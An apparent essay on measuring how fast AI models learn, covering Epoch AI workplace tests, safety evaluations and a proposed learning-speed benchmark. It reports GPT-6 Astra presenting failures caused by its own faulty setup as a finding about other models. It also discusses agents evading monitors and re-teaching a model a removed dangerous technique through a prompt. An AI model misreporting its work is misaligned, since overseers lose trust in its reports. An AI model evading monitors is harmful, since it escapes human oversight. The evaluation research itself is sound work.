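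This is one reason why better methods don't make compute unimportant. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. 机器之心 explains that researchers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Suppose a final training run takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If final runs make up 10 to 23 percent of research computing, as in the disclosures that Morrison and colleagues cite, the research behind the model took 3.5 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP in total. The final run looks efficient partly because earlier experiments, which its FLOP figure excludes, showed the researchers how to do it, much as the search for Quill's design did.

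Kaplan therefore has good reason to treat the compute used in a single run as a poor measure of capability. It is still a fair measure of one learning cost, though not of the total.

### Missing skill or slow learning at Epoch AI

If a model has a high index value but does poorly at an actual job, it may lack a skill or it may be bad at learning on the job. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent.

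*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models in November, including the two that led its Capabilities Index, and that none met the standard for an employee.

Two mistakes in the October test seem to have different causes. In the first, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher with no knowledge of Epoch AI would have suspected the setup, so the most likely explanation is a lack of skill or judgment.

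The other mistake looks more like a failure to learn. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer produced a simple one. Hong and colleagues also found that models in general did worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work such as coding. But the designer had presumably made charts for Epoch AI before and received colleagues' feedback on them. A newly hired designer with the same examples might also have made a cluttered chart.

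Epoch AI could separate the two explanations by having the model and a new designer each make ten charts, giving both the same examples at the start and the same comments after each chart. Suppose both score 60 percent on the first chart and the designer reaches 95 percent by the tenth. If the model has only reached 65 percent by then, it is a poor learner. If it reaches 95 percent by the fourth chart, it lacked only local knowledge, which comments on three charts were enough to supply. A test that grades only the first chart would give the model 60 percent in either case.

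A model that never improves can still be useful to an employer if it starts out good enough. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step.

### How learning speed bears on danger

Most safety tests check for particular dangerous abilities and, with good reason, ignore how a model acquired them. According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, some developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One such capability is helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons. Evaluators can test for it by having novices attempt a simulation of the main steps with and without the model. If the model raises their success rate from 10 to 40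 percent, it is dangerous whether it learned biology from one textbook or a million papers.

If a law applied only to systems that learn as efficiently as people, the developer of that model could claim an exemption because the model was trained on 10,000 times as many words as a child hears. The result would resemble Kaplan's example, in which a limit on loss blocks GPT-4.5 but allows the more capable o3.

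A list of dangerous abilities includes only those that the people who wrote it thought of. A model that learns most new tasks from a few examples can probably learn some dangerous ones that nobody has listed, so fast learning is a warning sign of risks beyond the list.

Learning speed also affects how long a safeguard lasts. Suppose a developer removes all the papers on a dangerous laboratory technique from a model's training data, and tests before release confirm that the model can't help with it. If the model would need 50,000 documents to learn the technique, only someone with a large collection and the means to retrain the model could teach it. If ten pages in a prompt are enough, anyone who has those pages could do so in a minute.

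The same reasoning applies to Kaplan's proposed tests of whether models can evade monitoring. Two agents might both fail to evade a monitor on their first attempt. One that succeeds on its sixth attempt is much more dangerous than one that needs 5,000 attempts, because people have far more chances to notice and stop the slow one. To distinguish the two agents, evaluators would have to let them try repeatedly and give them feedback.

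The efficiency of a developer's training methods is a separate concern, since a model trained with little compute isn't necessarily a fast learner. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) warns that under a limit on loss alone, companies would keep discovering better methods that they weren't yet allowed to use. If a company then broke the limit or a competitor stole the methods, capabilities could jump. backslashN worries that low compute requirements also undermine international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough for training.

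These arguments support testing a model more thoroughly if it learns quickly. A model that learns slowly is less likely to pick up new abilities after release, but that is no reason to overlook a dangerous ability it already has.

### An evaluation of learning

A practical test of learning speed could combine elements of the grid puzzles and the games. Evaluators would first write 40 secret tasks after the models' training has ended. In half of them, the learner would use examples to work out a rule, such as an invented factory's code for labeling parts. In the other half, it would learn by acting, such as by pressing unmarked switches on an invented control panel.

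The evaluators would then check that the tasks are new. Each question has 20 possible answers, so a learner with no examples should score about 5 percent. If a model scores much higher than that, or describes the code before seeing any labels, the evaluators would discard the task.

Next, they would limit the learner to 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 examples, or to 10, 30, 100 or 300 actions, and test it on new questions about the same code or panel. They would vary one resource at a time and set generous limits on the others, so that a model doesn't fail for lack of time to think. Each attempt has to begin in a fresh session, because otherwise a model that had three examples in one round and ten in the next would have had 13.

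A model's score also depends on its harness. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* distinguishes low from high "elicitation", the effort put into a trained model's harness and prompts. Evaluators could run every task with a common harness and again with the developer's own, and publish both scores. They would also record all the tokens the model reads and writes, and the energy its chips use, plus the overhead for servers and cooling.

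People would take the same tests under the same limits, with notes allowed, and the averages would include those who fail. Evaluators can't erase a person's memory between rounds, so each person could try a given task only once. With 20 tasks at five limits and 20 at four, there are 180 combinations of task and limit. Testing ten people on each would take 1,800 attempts. If each attempt takes 15 minutes, that would fill 300 sessions of 90 minutes. At the $115 per session that ARC Prize paid, the total would be $34,500.

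Suppose two invented models, Heron and Marten, both have an index value of 160 and a time horizon of 12 hours. Their average scores on the new test, with the developers' harnesses, are:

| Practice allowed | Heron | Marten | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No examples | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 examples | 35% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 examples | 62% | 22% | 72% |
| 30 examples | 80% | 45% | 82% |
| 100 examples | 88% | 80% | 86% |
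| 10 actions | 12% | 15% | 14% |
| 30 actions | 25% | 48% | 45% |
| 100 actions | 55% | 80% | 76% |
| 300 actions | 80% | 90% | 88% |

Plotted on a graph with a logarithmic scale for practice, each column gives one curve for examples and another for actions. The evaluators can read off where each curve reaches a useful level, here 80 percent, and add the tokens and energy used per task at that point:

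| To reach 80 percent | Heron | Marten | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Examples | 30 | 100 | About 24 |
| Tokens, learning from examples | 40,000 | 900,000 | – |
| Energy, learning from examples (watt-hours) | 20 | 90 | 25 |
| Actions | 300 | 100 | About 144 |
| Tokens, learning by acting | 600,000 | 700,000 | – |
| Energy, learning by acting (watt-hours) | 300 | 70 | 33 |

The figures for people assume a 100-watt body working for 15 minutes on examples and 20 minutes on actions. Heron learns from examples almost as efficiently as people do and uses slightly less energy. Marten needs over three times as many examples as Heron but only a third as many actions, fewer than people need.

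Combining these results into a single score would be a mistake, because the two models would look almost identical, as they did on the index. Compared with people, Heron needs 1.25 times as many examples and 2.1 times as many actions, for a geometric mean of 1.6. Marten needs 4.2 times as many examples and 0.7 times as many actions, for a geometric mean of 1.7.

If the results were kept separate, evaluators could use them to choose what to test next. They could retest Heron for dangerous abilities after giving it a few relevant documents, and retest Marten after letting it practice in a simulated computer network. If Marten already knew how to make a weapon, its slow learning from examples wouldn't matter, and evaluators would have to rely on the ordinary tests to detect that knowledge.

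### What outsiders can't measure

Outside evaluators could run most of this test now on any public model, but they would need the developer's help to interpret the results. They can't search the training data, so they couldn't tell whether Heron learns quickly in general or was trained on thousands of invented codes. A starting score at chance shows only that the model doesn't already know this particular code.

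They also can't measure the energy, for the same reasons nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much Astra used per game, so the energy rows in Heron's and Marten's results would be blank.

Training compute is usually secret as well. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged a competitive downside to revealing even the general range. Anthropic said that "most" of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, but gave no figure for any particular model. A reply to backslashN notes that the largest Claude models could still have used more. Outsiders therefore can't calculate any Claude model's capability per unit of training compute, or check how much of Anthropic's progress came from better methods.

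Outsiders can't test the most capable models, because companies keep them in-house for months. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. Outsiders can't reproduce those scores either. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the group's work, Anthropic's version of the index relies on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its values aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

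In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it allocates its compute. It also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. These evaluators could run learning tests on unreleased models and check the training data for similar tasks.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job, with its purpose, chip type and GPU-hours. An auditor who also knew how much power the chips drew could use that log to calculate the energy used by a whole research program, including the failed experiments that a figure for one training run leaves out.
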